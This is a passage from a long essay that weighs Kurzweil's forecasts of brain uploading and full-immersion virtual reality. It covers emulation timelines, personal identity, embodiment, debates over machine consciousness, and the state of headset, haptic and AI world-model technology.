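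Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation* project, gives dates that he calls optimistic. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that, and the costs could be ten times higher. The Allen Institute, where one of his co-authors works, also puts a human emulation a few decades away.

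The optimistic estimate is a few years after Kurzweil's 2045, and the pessimistic one is close to 2100. The people making these estimates want the field to grow, and Shiu, another co-author, owns shares in Eon, so they probably have no reason to be too pessimistic. Kurzweil's singularity doesn't strictly depend on scanning, because he expects people to merge with computers through nanobots. But if the nanobots aren't ready by 2045, scanning probably won't be either.

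Much more capable AI could change this by tracing neurons, planning experiments and writing better models. Schons doubts that it would speed up every step, because tissue still has to be cut, soaked and photographed, and chemistry limits how fast that can happen. The forum memo suggests that if superintelligent AI already existed, a human emulation would take six months if everything went right the first time, and more realistically over a year. If the memo is right, the date of the first emulation depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives, and people would become nonbiological only after machines had become more intelligent than they are.

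Schons's dates are also for emulating a generic human brain. Researchers will probably combine data from many people, so the first emulation won't have any particular person's memories or character. It could be a great scientific achievement without allowing anyone to become nonbiological.

### Would the person survive?

Even if engineers copied a particular person and the copy were conscious, it might still be somebody else. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and three views matter most here.

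On the psychological-continuity view, a person survives if someone later has memories, intentions and character that developed from theirs in the right way. On the biological view, which Eric Olson defends in *The Human Animal* (1997), a person is a living organism and lasts only as long as the organism does. Moravec and Kurzweil hold a pattern view. They argue that the pattern must be what lasts, because the body constantly replaces its atoms, as a river replaces its water. This view is close to the psychological one, but makes it easier to think of a person as something that can exist in many places, like a piece of music.

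Gradual replacement is the easiest case to accept. If surgeons replaced one percent of a woman's brain every month, and she kept her job, friends and memories throughout, it seems absurd that she could die in month 47 without anybody noticing, including her. But small steps can add up to a big change, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time even if no single hair makes the difference. On the biological view, she may survive the early operations but not the loss of all her living tissue. The fact that a living body replaces its own atoms doesn't settle the question, because the surgeons are removing living cells.

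Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest kind, but he also notes that accepting it makes faster uploading hard to reject. If a person survives having their brain replaced over eight years, they should presumably survive a replacement that takes a day, or a second. A one-second replacement is almost the same as destroying the brain and switching on a copy. Someone who accepts the slow version but rejects the fast one has to explain why speed matters.

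Now suppose that a scan destroys her brain and engineers start two copies in different rooms. Each remembers her childhood and believes that she is the original. They can't both be her, at least in the ordinary sense. If both were her, they would be the same person as each other. But one may be frightened while the other is calm, and within an hour they will have different memories.

Choosing one of them would be arbitrary. Many defenders of psychological continuity say that she survives only if there is exactly one successor. Oddly, whether the woman in the left room is the original would then depend on whether an engineer pressed a button in the right room. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concluded from cases like this that people should care about whether someone continues their mental life, rather than about identity, and that two successors could be as good as one.

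| Case | Psychological continuity | Biological view | Pattern view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual replacement | She survives | She dies once too little living tissue remains | She survives |
| A scan destroys her brain and one copy runs | She survives, if a scan counts as the right kind of link | She dies | She survives |
| A scan destroys her brain and two copies run | Usually, neither copy is her | She dies | Her pattern survives twice |

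The philosopher Susan Schneider argues against the pattern view in *Artificial You* (2019). A pattern or program is abstract, like an equation, and can have any number of copies, whereas a person is a particular thing with one location and one history. If the scan had left the woman alive, she would have gone home from the laboratory while the copy stayed in the computer, and she would be unlikely to accept death just because her pattern was safe. It's hard to see how destroying her brain during the scan could turn the copy into her.

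Schneider's warning about enhancement, which Fortune quoted, applies even to people who never copy themselves. Someone who adds new senses, deletes old memories and thinks a thousand times faster may not keep enough of the old pattern to count as the same person, even by Kurzweil's standard. This objection seems strongest against the outcome Kurzweil most wants, in which the biological part becomes a tiny fraction of the mind. But a four-year-old also grows into a very different adult, so nobody can say exactly how much change is too much.

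In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil accepted that a copy of him, made while he slept, would not be him, and that he would not agree to die because it existed. He also thought he would survive gradual replacement, even though it could end with the same machine as copying. He left this puzzle unresolved but has always leaned towards continuity, which is one reason he prefers to add to the brain little by little.

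His more recent forecast, in which a digital brain keeps copying itself so that the person can outlive the biological brain, is harder to defend. If the digital part has already become most of the person, as he expects, losing the biological part might be like losing a small piece of the brain. A backup that starts after the rest of the person is gone is much more like the copy he refused to die for. Someone who shares Parfit's view may not mind the difference, but someone who wants to wake up as the same individual has good reason to care about it.

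## Does a mind need a living body?

A mind copied from a brain scan would have no living body, and neither would an AI. According to the thesis of embodiment, this matters because thought or experience depends on having a body that senses, acts and, in stronger versions, keeps itself alive. Writers often conflate three claims under this heading: that nothing can be intelligent without a body, that a human mind would break down without at least a simulated body, and, most radically, that only a living thing can be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that thing. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a program with no body could be highly intelligent without being conscious, and an uploaded person might need a simulated body to stay sane even if AIs do not.

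### Intelligence without a body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the classic case that intelligence needs a body. AI researchers at the time mostly wrote programs that applied explicit rules to explicit facts. Dreyfus thought that human intelligence rests on know-how, which people cannot fully put into rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine. Rules also don't settle which facts matter at a given moment, because each rule about relevance needs another rule for when to apply it. In Dreyfus's view, people avoid this regress because they have bodies with needs and habits, so a tired person sees a chair as something to sit on without having to deduce it.

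Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch developed a related view, called enactivism, in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that an animal perceives by moving around, and they drew on a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Kittens raised in the dark spent a few hours a day in a lit carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so the two saw much the same things. The kittens that had been carried later failed to put out their paws as a surface approached, and did not avoid a steep drop. The experiment is good evidence that kittens need to move to connect sight with action, but much weaker evidence that a mind needs to move to reason.

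The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered Dreyfus with a case described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Madeleine, who was blind from birth and had cerebral palsy, had never used her hands, but she had learned a great deal from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that moved through the world, so she could partly share other people's experience. That reply is fair, but it weakens his position, because if so little bodily skill is enough, the skills he described can't be what makes general intelligence possible.

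AI models are a harder case for Dreyfus's view, because most of them learned from text and images and never had a body, but they have produced the proofs described earlier. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not be enough, and the systems that succeeded learned from examples instead. But he thought a neural network would need a humanlike body, with human needs and the possibility of injury, to generalise as people do. That now looks wrong, at least in language and mathematics.

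A defender of embodiment can reply that the models got their know-how from text written by people with bodies, whose descriptions of driving, cooking and falling over contain a lot of what they learned through physical experience. This may well be true. It would mean that intelligence could not have begun without bodies, but it would not undermine Kurzweil's forecast, since the machines he predicts would also inherit what humans know.

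*Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995) gives a different reason for taking bodies seriously. In the first robot laboratories, some programs reasoned about as well as college freshmen, while others took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec attributes this contrast to evolution. Animals have been perfecting sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it. He therefore expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, as machines acquired animal abilities a few at a time. His explanation has held up better than his strategy, since AI reached research mathematics without first acquiring the abilities of a lizard or a mouse.

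AI models are still weak at perception. Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, which has 544 questions that people find easy. A sample question in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but only 86 percent when they had to be right every time, including on slight variations. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those errors than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is a harder test, with 2,876 visual questions that people can solve. The best of eight models reached only 65.6 percent, even with three attempts at each question.

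An enactivist would expect errors of this kind, but they have other possible causes. A model may receive too coarse a version of the image, or may have had too little practice with questions about fine detail. *HumanSightBench* warns that accuracy alone does not isolate the cause of an error. The neon-sign question is also a poor test of embodiment, because a person paralysed from birth could answer it. Google also reports that leading models improved significantly on its exam in six months, though they presumably still had no bodies.

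A better test would train two copies of a model on the same images, with one copy controlling the camera and the other only watching, like the kittens. If the active copy saw much better, a body would be useful for learning to see, though it might not be necessary, because more images might make up the difference.

### Would an uploaded person need a simulated body?

Moravec argued that an uploaded person would often lack a physical body but would almost never lack the illusion of having one. A human brain, unlike an AI, developed inside a body and is used to receiving signals from it. His evidence came from sensory deprivation tanks, in which a person floats in body-temperature salt water in darkness and silence. After twelve hours, he wrote, the person begins to hallucinate. He compared the mind to a television tuned to an empty channel, which turns up the amplification until it finds patterns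 in the noise. He exempted AIs because a chess program, for example, has no use for the look or feel of the pieces.

Psychologists have studied sensory deprivation since the 1950s. At McGill University, Bexton, Heron and Scott (1954) paid students to lie on a bed for as long as they could, wearing frosted goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. Most lasted two or three days. All 14 students the team questioned about imagery saw at least dots, lines or simple patterns. Seven saw isolated objects or figures, and three saw whole scenes, including squirrels marching across a snowfield with sacks over their shoulders.

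Expectations explain some of the more dramatic results of sensory deprivation. Orne and Scheibe (1964) had volunteers sit in an ordinary lit room for four hours. Those who had first signed a medical release and seen a tray of emergency drugs and a panic button showed many of the classic effects of sensory deprivation, while those told they were a control group showed far fewer. Flotation tanks have since become a way to relax. Feinstein and colleagues (2018) found that an hour of floating reduced anxiety in 50 people with anxiety and stress-related disorders.

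But suggestion can't explain everything. Merabet and colleagues (2004) blindfolded 13 healthy people for five days, and ten of them had visual hallucinations, mostly starting within the first day or two. Those ten knew what they saw was not real. This fits Moravec's television comparison quite well, but hallucinating is not the same as going mad, and twelve hours is not a threshold.

The danger could also be larger than he thought, because his evidence comes from people who still had bodies. A person in a tank still breathes, digests food and has a heartbeat, which many people notice more when there is little else to sense. An uploaded brain without a body would lose these signals too, and its commands to move would have no effect. Nobody has been in that condition, so the experiments can't show what it would do to a mind.

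The simulated body would therefore need internal organs as well as skin, eyes and ears. Moravec thought that an uploaded person could eventually save effort by simulating only the details they notice. That might work for a person's surroundings, but the body affects the mind in many ways that people don't notice. People rarely sense their thyroid hormones, yet too little of them can cause depression and slow thinking. Even the timing of a heartbeat can matter. Garfinkel and colleagues (2014) found that people judge fearful faces to be more intense when they see them just as the heart contracts.

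In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth proposes that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive. It uses predictions about the outside world mostly to work out what is there, but it uses predictions about the heart, lungs and gut to control them. For example, it raises blood pressure when a person stands up, which prevents fainting. Emotions may be how this regulation feels. If he is right, a simulated person would need more than a recorded heartbeat playing on a loop. The simulated heart would have to speed up when the person was frightened, and the brain would have to sense the change.

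A simulated body only has to reproduce the nerve signals and chemicals that the brain receives, so it does not need to include every cell in the liver. HumMod, a model that physiologists use to study the whole body, has about 5,000 variables, such as blood pressure, hormone levels and kidney function, and runs on an ordinary computer. It does not produce the detailed signals of individual nerves, but even a much finer model would need little computation compared with the 10¹⁹ operations per second of a detailed brain emulation. Moravec was more generous and allowed a thousand times as much storage for the body and its immediate surroundings as for the brain.

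People can also lose some of these signals and remain themselves. A newly transplanted heart has no working nerve connection to the brain, but the patient can still feel afraid. People with severe spinal injuries lose most feeling below the neck and still have emotions, although studies disagree about whether the emotions become weaker. Both groups still have other channels, including hormones in the blood. So Moravec was probably right that an uploaded person would need a simulated body, but building one is an additional engineering task, much easier than simulating the brain.

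### Replacing neurons one at a time

If consciousness requires life, simulating bodily processes such as a heartbeat would not make a software mind conscious. The opposing view, substrate independence, holds that consciousness depends on a system's organisation rather than its material. Seth prefers the term "substrate flexibility", because hardly anyone thinks that every material would do. The relevant material for software minds is silicon.

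The best-known argument that silicon can support consciousness uses the same operation as Moravec's gradual replacement, but concerns whether experience would continue rather than whether the person would survive. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) starts by assuming, contrary to what he wants to prove, that a silicon system organised exactly like his brain would have no experience. He then imagines replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every electrical and chemical signal just as the neurons did, connecting neighbouring chips directly, until only chips are left. His behaviour never changes, because the organisation never does, but by assumption his experience has gone by the end.

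Consciousness could have vanished all at once when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron. If so, they could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that neuron, or perhaps only a few molecules inside it, back and forth. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because no known fundamental law works in such jumps.

Otherwise, experience must fade. Chalmers imagines a man called Joe who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a slight twinge. He reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences and can never find out. Chalmers concedes that this is logically possible but thinks it very implausible. He concludes that if a system has the same organisation as a conscious one, in fine enough detail,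 it has the same experiences.

In a second version, a switch moves control between the biological brain and its silicon duplicate. If the two had different experiences, the person's experience would "dance" as the switch flipped, but they could not notice any change. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, objects that it would not be absurd for someone introspecting to miss a real difference. Ned Block makes a similar point and adds that the argument begs the question, because if consciousness depends on biology, replacing the biology changes it, whatever the person reports.

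People do miss surprisingly large changes in what they see, so this objection has some force against the dancing version. It is less convincing about Joe, who is wrong all the time, even when he attends carefully to his headache, and not just when something changes briefly. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* appeals instead to vagueness. If consciousness has borderline cases, as baldness does, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe is conscious, and then it is less clear that he is badly mistaken about anything.

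Seth thinks the surgery could not work. He draws on the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who argue that what neurons do depends too heavily on what they are made of for a chip to replace them. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by drifting through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful chemicals that build up inside them. A chip would have to imitate this firing even though it has no such chemicals to clear. If the chips changed the patient's behaviour even slightly, there would be no reason to expect the patient's experience to stay the same.

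Chalmers can answer that the surgeons should replace whatever matters, including the cells around the neurons. That answer is good in principle, but it limits what he has shown. Mogensen points out that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the right organisation. The argument gives a good reason to think that a perfect functional duplicate of a brain would be conscious, but it doesn't show that a computer can be such a duplicate. The detailed emulation model described earlier would not be one, because it omits many of the brain's chemical signals.

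### Is a simulated mind a mind?

The philosopher John Searle raised a different objection when he reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. He accused Kurzweil of confusing the simulation of a process with the process itself, and argued that we should no more expect a computer simulation of a brain to produce consciousness than a simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Kurzweil replied that he meant a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain's causal powers, and that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest the pizza.

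Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" can mean giving the same answers or having the same conscious thoughts. A pocket calculator is equivalent to a person doing a sum only in the first sense. Kurzweil's example of an artificial stomach supports Searle more than Kurzweil realised. The stomach digests because it contains acid and enzymes, or substitutes that act on real food in the same way, and not because it runs the right program. It is a good precedent for replacing parts of a brain with physical devices, but a poor one for uploading.

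Searle did not think that consciousness needs living cells. He wrote that he had no objection in principle to an artificial brain with a different chemistry, provided it had the same power to cause consciousness. But he denied that running a program could guarantee that power. He illustrated this with a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. The man does everything a computer does, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

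Kurzweil replied that the man is only a small part of the system, and that the understanding would belong to the whole pattern of rules and notes. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. Searle thought that adding more symbols could not help, because nothing in the room connects any symbol to its meaning. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, saw a chasm between the intuitions of traditional philosophy and those of the newer sciences of mind. That seems to describe the stalemate accurately, since each side finds its own view obvious and the other's absurd.

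Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, have a better reply to the stomach example. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet. If a process is itself a computation, simulating it produces the real thing. Seth accepts this, so the disagreement is over whether consciousness is a computation. Saying that simulated rain would feel wet to simulated people doesn't help, because it assumes that simulated people feel anything.

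### The argument from life

Seth thinks consciousness is more like rain, and he offers a positive argument as well as doubts about computers. He defends a version of biological naturalism in which only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His argument starts from the brain's regulation of the body, which he thinks explains why emotions feel good or bad, while sights appear as objects arranged in space. He suggests that a basic, formless feeling of being alive may underlie all experience.

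He then argues that regulation also happens within each neuron, which stays alive by constantly rebuilding its own parts and maintaining the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory makes cars and a computer produces outputs, but neither makes itself. Seth connects the cell's work to the brain's through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory in which anything that keeps itself in existence can be described as reducing a kind of prediction error. If the principle is right, perception and metabolism are closely related, and the brain has no layer where hardware ends and software begins.

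He also makes an argument about energy. Digital computers use energy to keep every 1 and 0 exact, so that any machine can run the same program and get the same result. The brain is so efficient that it probably doesn't do this. Its computation may therefore be inseparable from the particular tissue that performs it. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls this mortal computation. The argument is a good reason to doubt that the brain works like a digital computer, but a weaker reason to doubt that a digital computer could reproduce what the brain does by using more energy.

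The argument from regulation has a similar weakness. It may explain why human experience is so concerned with the body, but it doesn't show that experience requires a body. Speech depends on breathing, but people can also use language by writing. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, all of them alive and maintaining themselves, yet people born without one are conscious. So the arrangement of living cells matters a great deal. Seth can accept this, since he claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, but the evidence leaves open the possibility that the arrangement alone produces it.

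Some of Seth's critics share his conclusion. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a more biological view of the mind but thinks Seth's reliance on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers could build them into machines. Seth partly agrees, because he does not insist that a conscious system be made of carbon. He thinks a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, and that a robot that maintained and rebuilt itself might one day qualify. He also says that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether."

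Software minds could lack experience even if consciousness doesn't require life. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a particular kind of physical cause and effect within a system. Under this theory, a network of artificial neurons with the right physical feedback connections would be conscious whatever it was made of. But an ordinary computer simulating that network has a different physical structure, so the simulation would have little or no consciousness, however accurate it was.

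| View | An accurate brain emulation on an ordinary computer | A brain rebuilt from artificial physical parts |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Conscious, if it has the same fine-grained organisation | Conscious, on the same condition |
| Searle | Running the program does not guarantee consciousness | Conscious, if the parts have the brain's causal powers |
| Integrated information theory | Little or no consciousness | Conscious, if the physical feedback is right |
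| Seth | Very unlikely to be conscious | Conscious only if it is in some sense alive |

### A civilisation with nobody in it

If Seth is right, Kurzweil's forecast about intelligence could come true in full without producing any conscious experience. Software minds could still prove theorems, run companies and hold elections in simulated cities. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared such a society to a Disneyland without children. The arguments that consciousness is biological don't rule out capable computers. Seth himself separates intelligence from consciousness, since intelligence is mostly about what a system does, and a good enough simulation can do it too.

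Virtual reality for living people would not be affected, since their brains would still be biological even with nanobots on the sensory nerves. The danger is greater for people who upload themselves, or who let machines take over more and more of their thinking. If experience faded as the biological part shrank, they might be in Joe's position. They would go on reporting rich experiences, and their friends would see no sign that anything was wrong.

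The opposite mistake could be just as serious. If software minds are conscious and people treat them as tools, their owners could create suffering on an enormous scale by copying a program. Mogensen notes that digital minds might have a greater capacity than humans for happiness and misery. Seth also takes this possibility seriously and thinks nobody should try to build a conscious machine for its own sake.

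No reliable test can distinguish these cases. Kurzweil expected that machines would eventually convince people by their behaviour. Searle replied that behaviour is no evidence once we know that it comes from shuffling symbols. His reply goes too far, since nobody knows that shuffling symbols can't produce consciousness. But a model that learned from human writing will describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any, so its descriptions are very weak evidence that it does.

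### What researchers thought in 2025 and 2026

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Dreksler, Caviola, Chalmers and colleagues, reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. The median researcher put the chance at 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. The respondents were experts on AI, not consciousness, but their answers show that Seth's view was not the usual one among AI researchers.

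His view nevertheless received a lot of attention. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* invited commentaries on his 2025 paper, and his shorter essay won that year's Berggruen Prize Essay Competition. In *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, Gardels (2026) praised the essay and contrasted it with the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, both of Google, that life is itself computational. If they are right, showing that consciousness depends on life would not rule out conscious computers.

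By November 2026, people working for large AI companies disagreed openly about whether AI was conscious. In the statements that Fortune collected, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, said that evidence of sophisticated cognition and "potentially consciousness" in AI was increasing quite rapidly. He expected a large share of researchers, perhaps most, to see AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said that AIs are not conscious and must stay that way if humanity is to flourish.

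Shevlin's forecast could come true because of an illusion. Seth compares the impression that a chatbot is conscious to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. If he is right, more people, including researchers, will feel that AIs are conscious as the systems become more fluent.

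## Can technology supply a complete virtual experience?

Living people have experiences, whether or not software minds can, so a virtual life for them depends mainly on engineering. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) expected the engineering to come in two stages. In the first, which he dated to 2009, glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, a tiny device in the ear would supply sound, and clothing would contain the electronics. People could meet and talk in a virtual place, but with only a limited sense of touch. In the second, which he dated to 2029, nanobots at the sensory nerves would supply all the senses.

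The nanobots would have to block real signals, supply virtual ones and detect intended movements. They would also have to keep the real limbs still without stopping the person's breathing. The nervous system does something similar during dreaming sleep, when it paralyses most muscles but spares the eyes and the diaphragm, so the kind of block Kurzweil describes is at least biologically possible.

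All of this has to happen quickly. In a headset, the picture should change within about 20 milliseconds of a head movement, or the scene seems unstable. Limb movements allow more time because a command takes about 20 milliseconds to get from the brain to the hand, the muscle needs a few tens of milliseconds to build up force, and the feeling of movement takes another 20 to return. Nanobots that intercepted the command inside the brain could use that time for computing.

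### Sight and hearing

Engineers measure a headset's sharpness in pixels per degree, the number of pixels in one degree of the user's view. The usual target was 60, which comes from the letter charts opticians use. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, tested that target by moving a screen towards and away from volunteers until they could no longer see fine patterns. The University of Cambridge reports that the average limit was 94 pixels per degree for grey patterns, 89 for red and green, and 53 for yellow and violet.

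The table compares this limit with two commercial headsets and two prototypes. The headset specifications come from *Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* (Heaney, 2026). *Windows on the Future* (Jaloza, 2025) describes the prototypes.

| Display | Pixels per degree | Field of view (horizontal × vertical) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quest 3 | 25 | 110° × 96° | On sale |
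| Meta VR Glasses | 37 | 70° × 66° | Due in spring 2027 |
| Tiramisu | 90 | 33° × 33° | Research prototype |
| Boba 3 | 30 | 180° × 120° | Research prototype |
| Human vision | About 94 | About 200° × 130° | |

Meta's two prototypes show that engineers can nearly match the eye's sharpness or its field of view, but not yet both in one headset. A wider view spreads the same number of pixels over a larger area, so the image is less sharp. Boba 3, the wide-view prototype, has about 16 million pixels for each eye and would need about ten times as many to match the eye's sharpness across the same view.

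Weight is another compromise. Meta (2026) reduced the weight of its glasses to about 100 grams by moving the computer and battery into a unit that clips to a pocket. Tiramisu is so heavy that the reviewer had to hold it up to his face, according to UploadVR's *Meta Tiramisu "Hyperrealistic VR" Hands-On*. The same article says that affordable headsets went from 6 pixels per degree, which would count as legal blindness, to 25 in a little more than a decade.

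To look real, a picture needs brightness and natural focus as well as sharpness. Tiramisu reaches a brightness of 1,400 nits, 14 times that of Quest 3, but a white page in full sun exceeds 10,000. Most headsets also have a fixed focus. When a virtual cup comes close, the eyes turn inwards but still have to focus on a more distant image. *Varifocal Displays Reduce the Impact of the Vergence-Accommodation Conflict* (2026) describes a display that adjusts its focus to remove this mismatch.

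Solving these problems doesn't require access to the optic nerve, because light can reach the retina through the front of the eye. In 2025 James Fong and colleagues at Berkeley used a laser to stimulate individual colour-sensitive cells. They mapped the cells in a small patch of each volunteer's retina, then aimed almost all the light at one type of cell. The volunteers saw an intense blue-green that no natural light can produce. The patch was only about a degree wide and the volunteers had to keep their gaze still, but the experiment shows how much control over vision is possible from outside the body.

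Hearing is easier still. Headphones can supply almost everything the ears detect if the software imitates how the listener's own head and outer ears alter sounds from different directions. They can't supply the bass that people feel in their chests at a concert, because people sense it by touch.

### Motion sickness and balance

A headset can simulate the view of racing down a hill, but it can't make the inner ear sense the acceleration. *Gaze Under Strain* (2026) describes sensory conflict as the most widely accepted explanation of the sickness that often follows. The eyes detect motion while the inner ear, muscles and joints sense that the body is still. The reverse happens in seasickness below deck, where the inner ear detects the ship's motion but the cabin looks stationary.

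Rival explanations for the nausea blame the struggle to keep a steady posture or the strain of following moving images. *Beyond the Lab* (Gottsacker, Bruder and colleagues, 2026) mentions a theory that the brain treats conflicting senses as a sign of poisoning, which would explain why people feel nauseous. In 1991 Bob Cheung and colleagues showed moving scenes to people whose inner ears no longer detected motion. None of them felt sick, which suggests that the inner ear plays some role.

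*Frequency-Dependent Reduction of Cybersickness in Virtual Reality* (2023) cites estimates that up to 95 percent of headset users have some symptoms and that up to 15 percent of sessions end early because of them. Gottsacker and colleagues had 263 headset owners take a virtual amusement-park ride at home, and the sickness developed much as it had in the laboratory. People who expected to feel sick were more likely to, so the conflict between the senses doesn't fully explain the sickness.

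Faster displays and better tracking remove the conflict that comes from delay, but they don't help when the user travels through the virtual world while sitting in a chair. Games often avoid the problem by letting players teleport, or by limiting them to the distance they can physically walk.

A more direct remedy is to stimulate the balance system. *Design and evaluation of a voltage-controlled current source for galvanic vestibular stimulation* explains that a weak current between electrodes behind the ears makes people feel that their heads are moving or tilting. *Exploring the Potentials of Wearable Technologies in Managing Vestibular Hypofunction* reports that researchers have combined this with a headset to supply missing motion cues and reduce sickness. But the current affects most of the balance nerve at once, while a real turn of the head excites some fibres and quiets others, so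 the current can produce a lurch to one side much more easily than the feeling of travelling along a particular road.

It also adds to the real signals without blocking them, and what a person sees does not easily override signals from the inner ear. In *Caloric vestibular stimulation induces vestibular circular vection*, Kirollos and Herdman (2023) used air to cool the fluid in volunteers' inner ears. The cooling made the volunteers feel that they were spinning, even when a headset showed them a stationary scene.

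Surgical implants can stimulate the balance nerve more precisely. At Johns Hopkins University, Margaret Chow and colleagues (2021) gave eight people an implant with separate electrodes for the three canals that detect rotation. Their balance and walking improved, but three lost most of the hearing in the implanted ear. Healthy people probably won't accept that risk for entertainment, though people with severe balance problems may.

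### Touch, force, smell and taste

Touch is harder to supply from outside because skin covers the whole body. The palm side of one hand has about 17,000 touch fibres. The HaptX G1, one of the most elaborate commercial gloves, presses on the skin with 135 small air-filled bubbles per hand and can brake the fingers when they close around a virtual object. The user must wear a pack that supplies the compressed air.

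Even a perfect glove could not simulate weight or stop the arm from passing through a virtual wall unless something anchored it to the room. On its own, it can only do things like stop a finger from bending. A robot arm or exoskeleton can provide the anchor, but it is bulky and expensive and could injure the user. Designers sometimes use a real object instead, such as an ordinary chair in the same place as the virtual one, which works very well as long as the scene doesn't change.

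The brain supplies part of a virtual experience itself. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the volunteer's hidden real hand at the same time, and many volunteers come to feel the touch on the rubber hand. The illusion weakens if the strokes are out of sync. A simulated body can therefore feel like the user's own even when its sensations are crude, as long as the user sees and feels each touch at the same time. But the brain has less information from which to create this feeling when the skin feels nothing.

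Smell and taste depend on chemicals, so a device that reproduces them needs a supply of chemicals. In 2023 a group at the City University of Hong Kong built a face mask with nine small heaters, each releasing a different scent from wax. People have about 400 types of smell receptor, and nobody has found a small set of scents that can be mixed to imitate all the others, the way red, green and blue light can be mixed to imitate other colours. Scents also linger after the scene has changed.

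In 2025 researchers at Ohio State University pumped sweet, sour, salty, bitter and savoury solutions into volunteers' mouths, and the volunteers could usually tell imitation lemonade from imitation fish soup. But eating also involves smell, texture, chewing and a full stomach. Kurzweil admitted in the interview *Ray Kurzweil* that sitting in a first-stage virtual café might be frustrating "if we can't eat."

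### Generating the world

This equipment needs a world to display. In an ordinary video game, artists build the objects and programmers write the rules. The computer stores the position of each object and draws it from the player's viewpoint many times a second. This keeps the world consistent, so a chair stays where the player left it, but somebody has to design every room.

Developers instead train an AI world model on large amounts of video until it can predict what comes next, including how the view changes when someone turns or moves forward. The user describes a scene and presses keys, and the model generates each new picture from the earlier pictures and the latest key press. Nobody has to program how water splashes, because the model has learned from video what splashes look like.

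Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generated scenes of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 24 frames a second that stayed consistent for a few minutes. It retained details for about a minute, so a user who walked away from a painted wall and came back within that time would usually find the same paint. Google DeepMind listed weaknesses including a narrow range of actions, trouble with several independent characters in one scene, and sessions that lasted minutes rather than hours.

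A headset is much more demanding. Meta's glasses can show about 1.3 billion pixels a second across both eyes, 60 times Genie 3's output. Genie 3 produces 24 pictures a second, so each lasts 42 milliseconds, twice the delay acceptable in a headset. While the model generates the next picture, software can shift the latest one slightly to follow the head, but this fails when a nearby object should move and reveal what was behind it.

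Another approach is to have AI generate a three-dimensional scene once and let an ordinary graphics program display it. World Labs' Marble, released in November 2025, works this way. The scene stays the same however long the user is away, and several people can share it, but making its contents behave realistically takes extra work. The best approach seems likely to combine a stored record of what exists with a model that fills in appearance and behaviour.

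A model also learns very little about the other senses from video. A video shows how a cup falls, but not how heavy the cup feels or whether its handle is warm. Developers would need either recordings of force, texture and smell, which are far scarcer than video, or a physical model from which to calculate these sensations.

### Computing only what someone can notice

A virtual world doesn't need to contain every atom of a real one. Even the picture can be simplified, because the eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze. Ashraf and colleagues removed fine detail from the edges of an example image, and a viewer who looks at the right spot doesn't notice. Meta's glasses will use cameras to track the eyes, so the computer can limit fine detail to where the user is looking.

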